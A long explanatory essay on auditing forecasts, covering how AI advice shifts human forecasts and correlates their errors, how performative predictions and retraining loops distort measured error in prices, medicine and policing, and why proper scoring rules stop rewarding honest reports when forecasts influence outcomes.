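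*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes a newer experiment, in which 12 three-person teams forecast without a language model and 14 with one. The experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score, which again does not show the direction of errors. It also compared people who adopted the model's answer, people who used it to check a guess, and people who worked back and forth with it. Participants settled into these styles on their own, so differences in accuracy may reflect who they were rather than how they used the model. The paper treats these comparisons as descriptive for this reason.

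### Recording forecasts before and after advice

In a simpler design, the auditor asks each person for a forecast, shows them the AI's advice, and asks again. Comparing the two answers shows whose forecast changed, by how much, and in which direction. But without a group that reconsiders without seeing the advice, the auditor cannot tell how much people would have changed their forecasts anyway. Writing down a first forecast may also make people more attached to it than they would be in ordinary use.

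Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used this design with 69 participants who played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand but presented it as coming from a city AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average size of the errors fell from 69.4 to 45.6 in the first set of rounds. Liu and Sinchaisri note that the drop may not be due to the advice alone, because the study had no concurrent group without advice.

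The estimated weight on advice depended on the method. Fitting one weight to all the revisions gave 0.65 for the city system and 0.55 for both the personal assistant and the expert. Averaging the share of the distance to the advice that each person moved gave 0.38 for the city system, 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more weight to rounds in which the advice was far from the person's own forecast. If the city system were 20 units too high and participants started unbiased, its two weights would predict final biases of 13 and about 8 units. An auditor can avoid choosing between the methods by comparing the mean signed error before and after the advice.

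Influence also depends on whether people seek the advice. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's recommendation. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw it, and only three saw it in all ten rounds.

### Comparing periods before and after AI

If nobody ran an experiment, an auditor can compare forecasts made before and after an AI tool became available. This shows how forecasters do their usual work, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. A comparison group without the tool helps if the two groups' forecasts would otherwise have changed in the same way.

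*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) applied this design to financial analysts. FactSet, a data vendor, added an AI assistant to its platform in December 2023. The accuracy of earnings forecasts in reports citing FactSet then fell by 0.157 standard deviations relative to other reports. The paper found no similar change for three rival vendors, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely cause. But analysts who cited FactSet may not have used its AI, and analysts in the comparison group may have used ChatGPT. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the kinds of reports in each group may have changed.

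*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same firms when Italy unexpectedly banned ChatGPT, and found that the ban reduced forecast accuracy. Analysts did not choose the ban, so self-selection is less of a concern here than with FactSet. Xue and colleagues studied a different tool and found the loss of accuracy mainly among analysts with heavy workloads, so the two results need not conflict. Neither result shows whether AI made analysts' forecasts higher or lower.

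### 179 questions spanning ChatGPT's launch

The language models in Spiro's first study overestimated on average. In Study 2, Spiro tested whether such errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro took the last community forecast before November 1 and the first after February 1, 2023. The community's forecasts had moved toward those of language models, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007).

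That correlation could arise without any AI influence. Suppose the community gave an event a 40% chance, a model gives it 80%, and the event eventually happens. If the community moved to 50%, it may simply have read the news. Spiro therefore fitted a regression that allows for movement toward the truth:

change = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)

The estimate of β₁ was 0.061, so the community moved about 6% of the way to the outcome. The estimate of β₂, the remaining pull toward the models, was 0.023 (p = 0.36). At that estimate, a model forecast 40 percentage points above the community's would raise the community's forecast by about 0.9 points.

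The result does not rule out influence. If the true coefficient were 0.023, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The 95% interval runs from −0.027 to +0.073, so the models' influence could have been as strong as the estimated influence of the truth. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect an effect of 0.023, but the reported standard error implies about 1,300.

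The timing also makes influence hard to find. The second forecast was often made only about two months after the launch, when few people may have been using ChatGPT to forecast. Spiro measured how far forecasts moved toward the answers of GPT-4o and other models that did not exist at the time. If the first version of ChatGPT gave different answers, forecasters could have copied it without moving toward the later models' answers. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a weighted median, which barely moves if a minority copy a chatbot.

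A significant coefficient would not have proved that the models influenced the community either. The outcome is a rough stand-in for the news available in early 2023, and some of that news suggested the wrong outcome, which could have misled the community and the models independently.

In Study 3, Spiro compared the models' average errors with the community's across five topics. The correlation was 0.87 for questions that resolved before the launch and −0.28 for later ones. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. But with only five topics, the 95% intervals are wide, about −0.04 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.93 to 0.80 for the second, so even the drop between them could be due to chance.

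The earlier correlation may also be partly an artefact, because both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes. If unusually many of the 16 earlier technology questions happened to resolve "no", the models' and the community's forecasts would both look too high on technology. I think inherited bias is plausible but largely untested by these data.

### Why shared errors matter

Averaging many forecasts works well when their errors are independent, but people who consult the same AI system may make correlated errors. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

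(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of forecasters, so the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70, this is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 1.43 here.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation among ten copies of a small Llama model trading in a simulated market. The effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the market grew from 5 to 40 agents. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

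The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference tuning, which trains a model to favour answers that evaluators preferred. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this tuning raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80, and in a 70-billion-parameter version from 0.47 to 0.75. The agents chose between answers to questions about common misconceptions. Such questions may produce more shared mistakes than forecasting does, so the figure of 1.4 may not apply to real prediction markets.

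The correlation between forecasters' errors also does not measure bias. If everyone gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss, although nobody is biased. If 100 forecasters are each 5 units too high on average, with independent scatter of standard deviation 10, the correlation is zero and the effective number is 100. Averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error from 125 to 26, but 25 of the remaining 26 is squared bias, which averaging does not reduce. An auditor should therefore report the mean error alongside the effective number.

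Advice from an AI system can make each person's forecast more accurate but the group's average forecast less accurate. Suppose ten people have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI system is equally accurate, with an error independent of theirs. If each person averages their own forecast with the system's, their mean squared error falls from 100 to 50. But the mean squared error of the group's average rises from 10 to 27.5, because every forecast includes half of the system's error.

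The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues provides tentative evidence of this effect. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the flawed assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but their group score, based on medians, was worse (0.28 against 0.15). With the question included, their group score was better. The description doesn't make clear whether the researchers scored the median forecast or took the median of individual errors, and the second method would not test the group's forecast.

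*Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a correction for groups that give a shared adviser too much or too little weight. The correction moves the average advised forecast toward or away from the average of people's first forecasts. In the example with ten people, the AI system should have a weight of only 1/11 in the group's average, so the best correction moves the advised average about 82% of the way back to the average first forecast. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecasts were at least as accurate as those of the advised group, the unadvised group and the AI system alone. The method requires people to record a forecast before they see the advice.

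## Measuring error when the forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts can influence both other forecasters and the events being forecast. In the late 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour that a sound bank will fail can ruin it, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a forecast that makes itself come true. Forecasts can also be self-defeating, meaning that they make themselves wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases.

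A forecaster can often publish a correct forecast about people who will react to it, by finding a number that will be correct once they have reacted, called a fixed point. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed this for election predictions, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for economic ones. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions for probability forecasts to have a fixed point. One exists if the true chance never jumps suddenly as the forecast changes, and there is only one if raising the forecast by a point always moves the true chance by clearly less than a point.

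When a forecast changes the outcome, there may be several fixed points, meaning forecasts that are correct once people have reacted to them, or none. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run would be correct at 10%, 60% or 90%. All three would pass a test for bias, though depositors would much prefer the first. Suppose instead that a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave exceeds 50%, and distancing always works. Any forecast above 50% prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so every forecast is wrong.

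Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that judges a loan applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

### Two questions an audit can ask

An auditor can ask whether a performative forecast was right about what happened after its release, or about the baseline outcome, meaning what would have happened without the forecast. A driver deciding when to leave needs a traffic forecast that is right about the actual traffic, including the effect of other drivers reading it. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the baseline risk. Withholding treatment because of a low risk score would be dangerous if the score is low only because doctors usually treat such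 patients.

Neither question settles whether the influence was good. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, contrasts researchers who want to counteract the influence of predictions with others who see it as potentially useful. A flood warning that gets people out of their homes has done its job, even if it also forecast deaths that never came. (Influence can also tempt a forecaster to choose whichever forecast will score best, and forecasts that are conditional on people's response can sometimes avoid the problem. The next section covers both.)

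### How influence distorts the mean error

The simplest model of influence is

y = b + kf + noise

Here b is the baseline outcome, f the forecast, and k the influence, or how much the outcome changes when the forecast rises by one unit. The noise averages zero. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast and averaging gives

measured mean error = error against the baseline − k × forecast

where the last two terms are also averages. The measured error equals the error against the baseline only if k is zero or the forecasts average zero. Two examples show how far apart they can be.

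| | Baseline | k | Forecast | Outcome | Measured error | Error against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise, in % | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| Flu admissions | 100 | −0.5 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 0 |

In the first row, shops read a forecast that prices will rise by 6% and raise their own prices to match. The forecast looks perfect, although prices would have risen by only 3% without the forecast. In the second row, a forecast of 100 flu admissions prompts a vaccination drive that halves that number. The forecast looks 50 too high, although there would have been exactly 100 admissions without the drive.

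Setting the measured error to zero gives the fixed point:

f = b / (1 − k)

This is 6 for prices and about 66.7 for flu. A forecast of 66.7 admissions would come true, but a hospital that used it to decide how much vaccine it needed would plan for 33 patients too few. Unless k or b is zero, no forecast can match both the baseline and the outcome.

Influence also distorts the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, by adding k to the slope. A forecaster who always gives the exact baseline would have a slope of 1 without influence, but if k is −0.5, the slope is 0.5 and the forecasts look exaggerated. Influence can also hide noise in the forecasts. If random noise makes up half their variance, regressing the baseline on the forecasts gives a slope of 0.5, but if k is +0.5, regressing the outcome on them gives a slope of 1. Knowledge and influence can both make outcomes rise with forecasts, so no amount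 of data on forecasts and outcomes alone would separate them.

The same problem arises with the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts, which Seong and Lee found to lean toward the Bank's target. If a high forecast leads the Bank to raise interest rates, inflation will end up lower than it would have been, so the forecast will look too high. A lean toward the target makes high forecasts too low, so the rate increases cannot explain the lean and may hide part of it. But firms that read a high forecast may raise their prices, pushing inflation further from the target than the Bank predicted. That could produce the lean even if the Bank had judged the baseline correctly.

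### Retraining on outcomes the forecast has changed

When a model's errors grow, developers often retrain it on recent outcomes. Suppose each new forecast is the average outcome that followed the previous one:

new forecast = b + k × old forecast

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides shows that each retraining multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point by k, so the forecasts settle at b/(1 − k) if k is between −1 and 1. The table shows the price example, starting with a model trained before its forecasts had any influence.

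| | Forecast | Outcome | Measured error | Error against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Retrained once | 4.5 | 5.25 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| Retrained twice | 5.25 | 5.625 | −0.375 | +2.25 |
| Eventually | 6 | 6 | 0 | +3 |

With each retraining, the model's measured error falls but its forecasts of the baseline get worse, so an auditor who tracked only measured error would conclude that the model was improving.

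With negative influence, the forecasts alternately rise and fall. The flu forecasts go from 100 to 50, 75 and 62.5, approaching 66.7. If k is −1.2, the swings grow. With a baseline of 100, a forecast of 50 leads to forecasts of 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9. If k is exactly −1, the forecasts alternate between two values forever, and if k is above 1, they normally move further and further in one direction.

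Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a forecast of the mean trained on squared error, their condition is that k lies between −1 and 1. They also analyse a method that takes smaller steps. In the example with k at −1.2, moving each forecast halfway to the latest outcome gives 50, 45 and 45.5, which is close to the fixed point.

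A forecast that retraining would not change can still be harmful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a student who studies less after a model predicts a poor exam result, and so gets a lower grade. The prediction comes true, but that is not evidence that the student lacked ability.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A patient's risk of a blood clot is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. Retraining could settle on a score of 30%, which leads to milder treatment and a real risk of 30%. These numbers fit the linear model with k at −2/3. Under that model, a score of 50%, the untreated risk, would have led to enough treatment to cut the real risk to about 17%, so retraining would have nearly doubled the patient's risk while removing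 the measured error.

### Measuring the influence

An auditor can measure k by changing the forecast for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The most direct way is to withhold some forecasts at random. The system still calculates and saves them, but nobody who could act on them sees them. The mean error of the withheld forecasts estimates the error against the baseline, whether or not the linear model holds. Subtracting the mean error of the released forecasts from it gives the influence. If price forecasts averaging 6 have a mean error of +3 when withheld and 0 when released, releasing them raised the outcome by 3, so k is 3/6, or 0.5.

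This takes more data than an ordinary test of bias. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the auditor needs about 392 independent cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30. The ordinary test needs 196 cases in total to detect a mean error of that size.

If withholding forecasts is unacceptable, the auditor can vary them slightly. For example, the auditor could toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each forecast by half a unit. The average outcome in the raised group minus the average in the lowered group then estimates k, because the two adjustments differ by one unit. With the same scatter around the original forecasts, 900 cases would give k to within about 0.2. But users would see numbers that differ from the system's actual forecasts, and if they know this they may trust the forecasts less.

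The two methods measure slightly different things. Withholding a forecast shows the total effect of releasing it, while making small changes to it shows how people respond to the number itself. People without a forecast still have expectations, so someone who already expected prices to rise by 5% may hardly react to a forecast of 6%.

Auditors can sometimes use a natural experiment to measure how forecasts change outcomes. An outage may hide the forecasts for a week, or a hospital may alert doctors only when a patient's predicted risk exceeds 20%, which lets an auditor compare patients just above and just below that threshold. These comparisons are informative only if nothing else differs between the groups. If a surge in patients caused the outage, the surge could also have affected outcomes. A comparison around 20% doesn't show how alerts affect patients at 60%.

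Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning yes/no predictions by coin toss while collecting data, before anyone trains a model, and then comparing how often the event happens in each group. Their formula for the number of cases needed in each group simplifies to

N = 3.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the event across the two groups and d is the difference between them. If the event happens 50% of the time after one prediction and 60% after the other, N is about 190. But the formula gives the size at which a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the influence about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many, or 390. If the rates are 50% and 51%, that number rises to about 39,000.

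Gower-Winter and Krempl found no existing dataset built to show whether predictions change outcomes, so they reused records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. The site had shown some recommended items in a randomly chosen position on the page, and they treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87), which does not prove that the two differ. The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 cases. The study shows that the test can work on real data, but not that forecasts influenced these customers, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

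All these methods assume that withheld forecasts stay hidden and that both groups' outcomes are measured the same way. Converting the result into a single k also assumes that influence is similar across cases. If forecasts raise half the outcomes and lower the other half by the same amount, the average influence is zero. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test could miss such effects, so a null result does not prove that forecasts have no effect. Calculating standard errors also requires care when a model's predictions affect the data used to estimate it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a central limit theorem for this setting, which researchers can use to build confidence intervals.

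### When one forecast affects other cases

Random withholding also assumes that a forecast affects only its own case. Suppose an agency sends flu forecasts to some towns and withholds them from others. As before, the baseline is 100 admissions, the forecast is 100 and k is −0.5, so towns with forecasts have 50 admissions. If vaccination in those towns also protects neighbouring towns, the towns without forecasts might have 80 admissions instead of 100. If the towns with forecasts buy up scarce vaccine, the towns without forecasts might have 120.

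Let s be the spillover, which is the effect per unit forecast that other towns' forecasts have on a town whose own forecast is withheld. The comparison then estimates k − s.

| | Admissions in withheld towns | Estimated k | Apparent error against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 100 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shared protection, s = −0.2 | 80 | −0.3 | +20 |
| Scarce vaccine, s = +0.2 | 120 | −0.7 | −20 |

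The spillover distorts both the estimated influence and the estimated baseline, and a larger sample would not correct this. The same thing happens in a hospital if doctors learn from scored patients which symptoms to worry about and then treat unscored patients differently.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole hospitals or regions that have little contact with each other. This makes the estimate less precise, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If 20 hospitals supply 100 patients each, and outcomes within a hospital have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 independent ones. This separation is impossible for some forecasts, such as a central bank's inflation forecast, which the bank cannot withhold from half the economy.

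### Whether withholding is ethical

Withholding a useful forecast can hurt someone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses this risk for patients in a hold-out set, whose doctors treat them without seeing a risk score. These patients can still get every treatment. The paper is mainly about keeping a score accurate when doctors act on it, but an auditor could use the same group to measure how much the score influences outcomes.

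Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the patients. Picking individuals at random gives the most representative group, but asking for consent would probably make it less representative, because some kinds of patients would refuse more often. Picking whole hospitals or areas at random gives neighbours the same care, but makes care depend on where people live. Accepting only volunteers respects patients' choices best, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work poorly for everyone else.

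The case for withholding also depends on what the score predicts. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors see the scores monthly and consider many other factors, so Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set would probably do little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimate of a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missed alert could be fatal. Chislett and colleagues consider withholding these scores a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

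Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical to give every patient a score. Withholding scores from a hold-out set confines the harm to the patients in that set, whereas a score retrained on treated patients can underestimate risk for everyone. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they estimated that the best hold-out set would contain 10,271 people (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little. These estimates rely on synthetic data designed to resemble the original patients. The two papers share authors, so their agreement on the value of hold-out sets is not independent support.

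Before launch, an operator can avoid much of the dilemma by running the system silently, saving its forecasts without showing them to anyone. The operator can then measure error against the baseline without taking away a service anyone already had. But the baseline will drift, so the silent run cannot replace a hold-out set forever.

### Accurate medical models that harm patients

A model that predicts patients' outcomes can harm patients even as its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy.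 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help more.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The AUC in the table is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model predicts a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half.

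| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After, model decides | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty additional deaths make the model look better because they widen the survival gap it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This definition is looser than Merton's because the model's predicted probabilities can still be wrong.

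The signed error does change in this example. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival, but they go untreated and only 30% survive, an error of +20 percentage points. The error would also be +20 points for a model that correctly gives some patients a 50% baseline risk of a heart attack, if they then receive a treatment that cuts the risk to 30%. The signed error therefore reflects the change in outcomes but not whether patients are better off. If the hospital retrains its model, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 30% and the error disappears, even though those patients still go untreated.

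Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then it either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference on average. Stable calibration, which an auditor would normally welcome, can therefore mean that the model is useless for choosing treatments. (It might still help a patient plan the coming months.)

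The proofs cover a simple setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes/no fact about each patient. Simulations showed that harm can occur with ordinary treatment effects, but the study used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often hospitals make this mistake. The paper recommends a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. It also notes that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI has focused on predictive performance, which would not catch the problem.

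### Police patrols and recorded crime

Forecasts can also change which outcomes get recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that uses past crime records to decide where to patrol. Each day one officer goes to one of two areas, with a probability equal to that area's share of recorded crime. Only crimes the officer finds there are recorded, and each one makes a return visit more likely.

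If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the records the model started with, so the model may never arrive at equal estimates for the two areas.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated patrols using past police records and estimated drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, in line with its share of estimated drug use, but it ended up with 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

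An auditor who compared these forecasts with police records would find no bias, because the system predicts that all recorded crime will be in the first area and all of it is. But the forecast is 43 percentage points higher than the area's estimated share of actual drug use. Withholding forecasts would not reveal this error if the auditor still relied on crimes found by patrols, because those records depend on where the police go. The auditor needs a measure that is independent of patrols, such as a survey of residents.

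The police can also correct the records. If 90% of patrols go to one of two areas, that area will produce nine times as many recorded crimes as the other, even when crime is equal. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. In their simulations, patrols then moved toward a split that matched actual crime. The correction cannot work once an area gets no patrols, because there are no records to correct, so a force would have to keep sending some patrols everywhere.

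These results come from a model and simulations, and no police force tested the correction in the field. The model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate and that patrols do not affect how often residents report it. It also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, sending them where a forecast predicts high crime could reduce recorded crime there, even if the forecast was right.

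### Feedback loops in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take "appropriate mitigation measures" against any loops that remain.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as judging creditworthiness, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

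The clause would not cover the radiotherapy model, which harms patients without ever being updated and so does not continue to learn. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that its developer retrains once a year. Article 15 also does not prescribe a test for feedback loops. A developer who checked only the error against recorded outcomes could see it shrink with each retraining, as in the price example, and conclude that the loop was under control.

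## Why scoring rules stop rewarding accurate forecasts

A forecast that changes its own outcome is hard to audit even when the forecaster is honest. It can also give the forecaster a reason to be dishonest, because scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

Suppose an event has a true chance q and the forecaster reports p. The Brier score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

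q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A lower score is better. The term (p − q)² is the inaccuracy of the report, and q(1 − q) is the unpredictability of the event, which is 0.25 for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty. If the report cannot affect q, the forecaster can improve the expected score only by reducing the inaccuracy, which is zero only when p = q.

In 1956, the computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly stated the condition that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted by Boeken and colleagues). The principal is the person who pays for the forecast. Most later work on scoring rules assumes the same condition.

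### A better score for a wrong forecast

Suppose investors read a forecast of whether a start-up will survive, and each 10 points on the forecast add 3 points to the true chance:

q = 0.28 + 0.3p

This is the linear influence model applied to a probability. A forecast of 40% is the fixed point, since 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.40. But putting this q into the expected Brier score gives

0.4p² − 0.26p + 0.28

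which is lowest at p = 0.26/0.8 = 0.325. The true chance is then 37.75%, so the best-scoring forecast is about 5 points too low.

The forecaster can get a better (lower) expected score by making the outcome more predictable. At the fixed point of 40%, the expected score is 0.24, all of which comes from unpredictability. Moving the forecast to 32.5% adds 0.0028 for inaccuracy but removes 0.0050 of unpredictability, because the true chance moves further from 50%. Some departure from the fixed point nearly always improves the expected score, because the penalty for inaccuracy is squared and so is tiny for a small misreport, while unpredictability falls roughly in proportion to the misreport.

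The table compares four ways a forecast could influence the start-up, all with a fixed point of 40%.

| True chance, given report p | Best report | True chance then | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 + 0.3p | 32.5% | 37.75% | −5.25 |
| 0.20 + 0.5p | 0% | 20% | −20 |
| 0.04 + 0.9p | 0% | 4% | −4 |
| 0.52 − 0.3p | 41.9% | 39.4% | +2.4 |

When the influence is 0.5, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.1p, which rises with the reported chance p. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by predicting certain failure, although the start-up still has a 20% chance of success. When the influence is 0.9, the same forecast is off by only 4 percentage points because it nearly makes itself true. An auditor might find that error tolerable, but the forecast has cut the start-up's chance of success from 40% to 4%. In the last row, a higher forecast lowers the true chance, as when success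 looks so likely that rivals enter the market, and the best-scoring forecast is too high instead of too low.

The mean error may not reveal any of this. If the influence is 0.3 and the fixed point is 60% instead of 40%, the best report is 67.5% and the true chance is 62.25%, an error of +5.25 points. Across equal numbers of start-ups with fixed points of 40% and 60%, the mean error is zero. Regressing outcomes on forecasts gives a slope of 0.7, which looks like the usual result of forecasts being too extreme, so an auditor could easily blame poor calibration when the forecasters are reporting what the score rewards.

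### Choosing among accurate forecasts

In the bank-run example, the newspaper's forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues use this formula for the chance of a run:

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90% (lower is better). A forecaster who never misreported but cared only about the score would avoid 60% and have no preference between 10%, where the bank probably survives, and 90%, where it probably collapses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score), a fixed point that lies between others never has the best expected score among them.

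A forecaster willing to misreport would be worse for the depositors. Announcing that a run is certain makes its true chance 94.6%, which gives an expected score of 0.054, the best of any report. The forecast is off by just over 5 percentage points, and the bank almost certainly fails.

### How far the best report can stray

The problem in the start-up example is general. Oesterheld and colleagues consider drawing the relation between report and true chance at random from a broad family of smooth curves. With probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 gets the best score, whichever smooth, strictly proper rule the evaluator uses.

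They also limit the size of the error. Let L be the fastest rate at which the true chance responds to the report. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the best report satisfies

|p − q| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

The start-up example reaches this limit exactly, since 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525. The error can never exceed L/2. If an auditor's withholding experiment shows an influence of at most 0.1 everywhere, trying to maximize the score cannot explain a bias of more than 5 percentage points. The limit is tighter, at about 0.22L, for the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. Under that score, the best report on the start-up is 33.4%, against a true chance of 38.0%.

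For questions with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear influences and got results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. At that distance, if only two of the five probabilities were wrong, one would be about 7 percentage points too high and the other about 7 too low. Real influences may be much weaker than these random ones.

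For yes/no questions, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the evaluator likes. One such rule pays the forecaster

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and higher is better. If the true chance rises by k for each unit of p, the best report between 0 and 1 is k/K above the true chance. With k at 0.3 and K at 30, the start-up forecast would be 41.4% and its true chance 40.4%, an error of 1 point.

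But the rule penalises errors very unevenly. With K at 30, a small error near 75% lowers the expected score about 3 million times as much as the same error near 25%. Training a model on this rule would therefore do little to improve its forecasts of unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparably small error has this fault, and that it gets exponentially worse as the permitted error shrinks. The rule also gives accurate forecasts a higher score when p is higher, so in the bank-run example it favours the 90% fixed point. The newspaper could ask for the chance that the bank *survives* instead, but it would have to know beforehand which outcome it wanted to encourage.

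With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength L. A forecaster can shift probability between outcomes in a way that barely changes its score for accuracy, while people's response to the shift makes the result more predictable. When L is small, the error an evaluator must accept grows at least in proportion to L.

### Penalties for misreporting

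An evaluator could keep the Brier score and punish dishonesty separately. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the gap between the report and the chance the event had before the forecast. For the start-up, that chance is 40%. If the expected penalty is m times the squared gap, Chan's formula gives a best report of

0.40 − 0.06 / (0.8 + 2m)

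With no audit, this is 32.5%. It rises to 37.9% when m is 1 and to 39.7% when m is 10, but it never reaches 40% under any finite penalty. Small departures from an honest report barely change the penalty or the squared inaccuracy, so a small enough misreport still benefits the forecaster. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule and every original chance except 0%, 50% and 100%.

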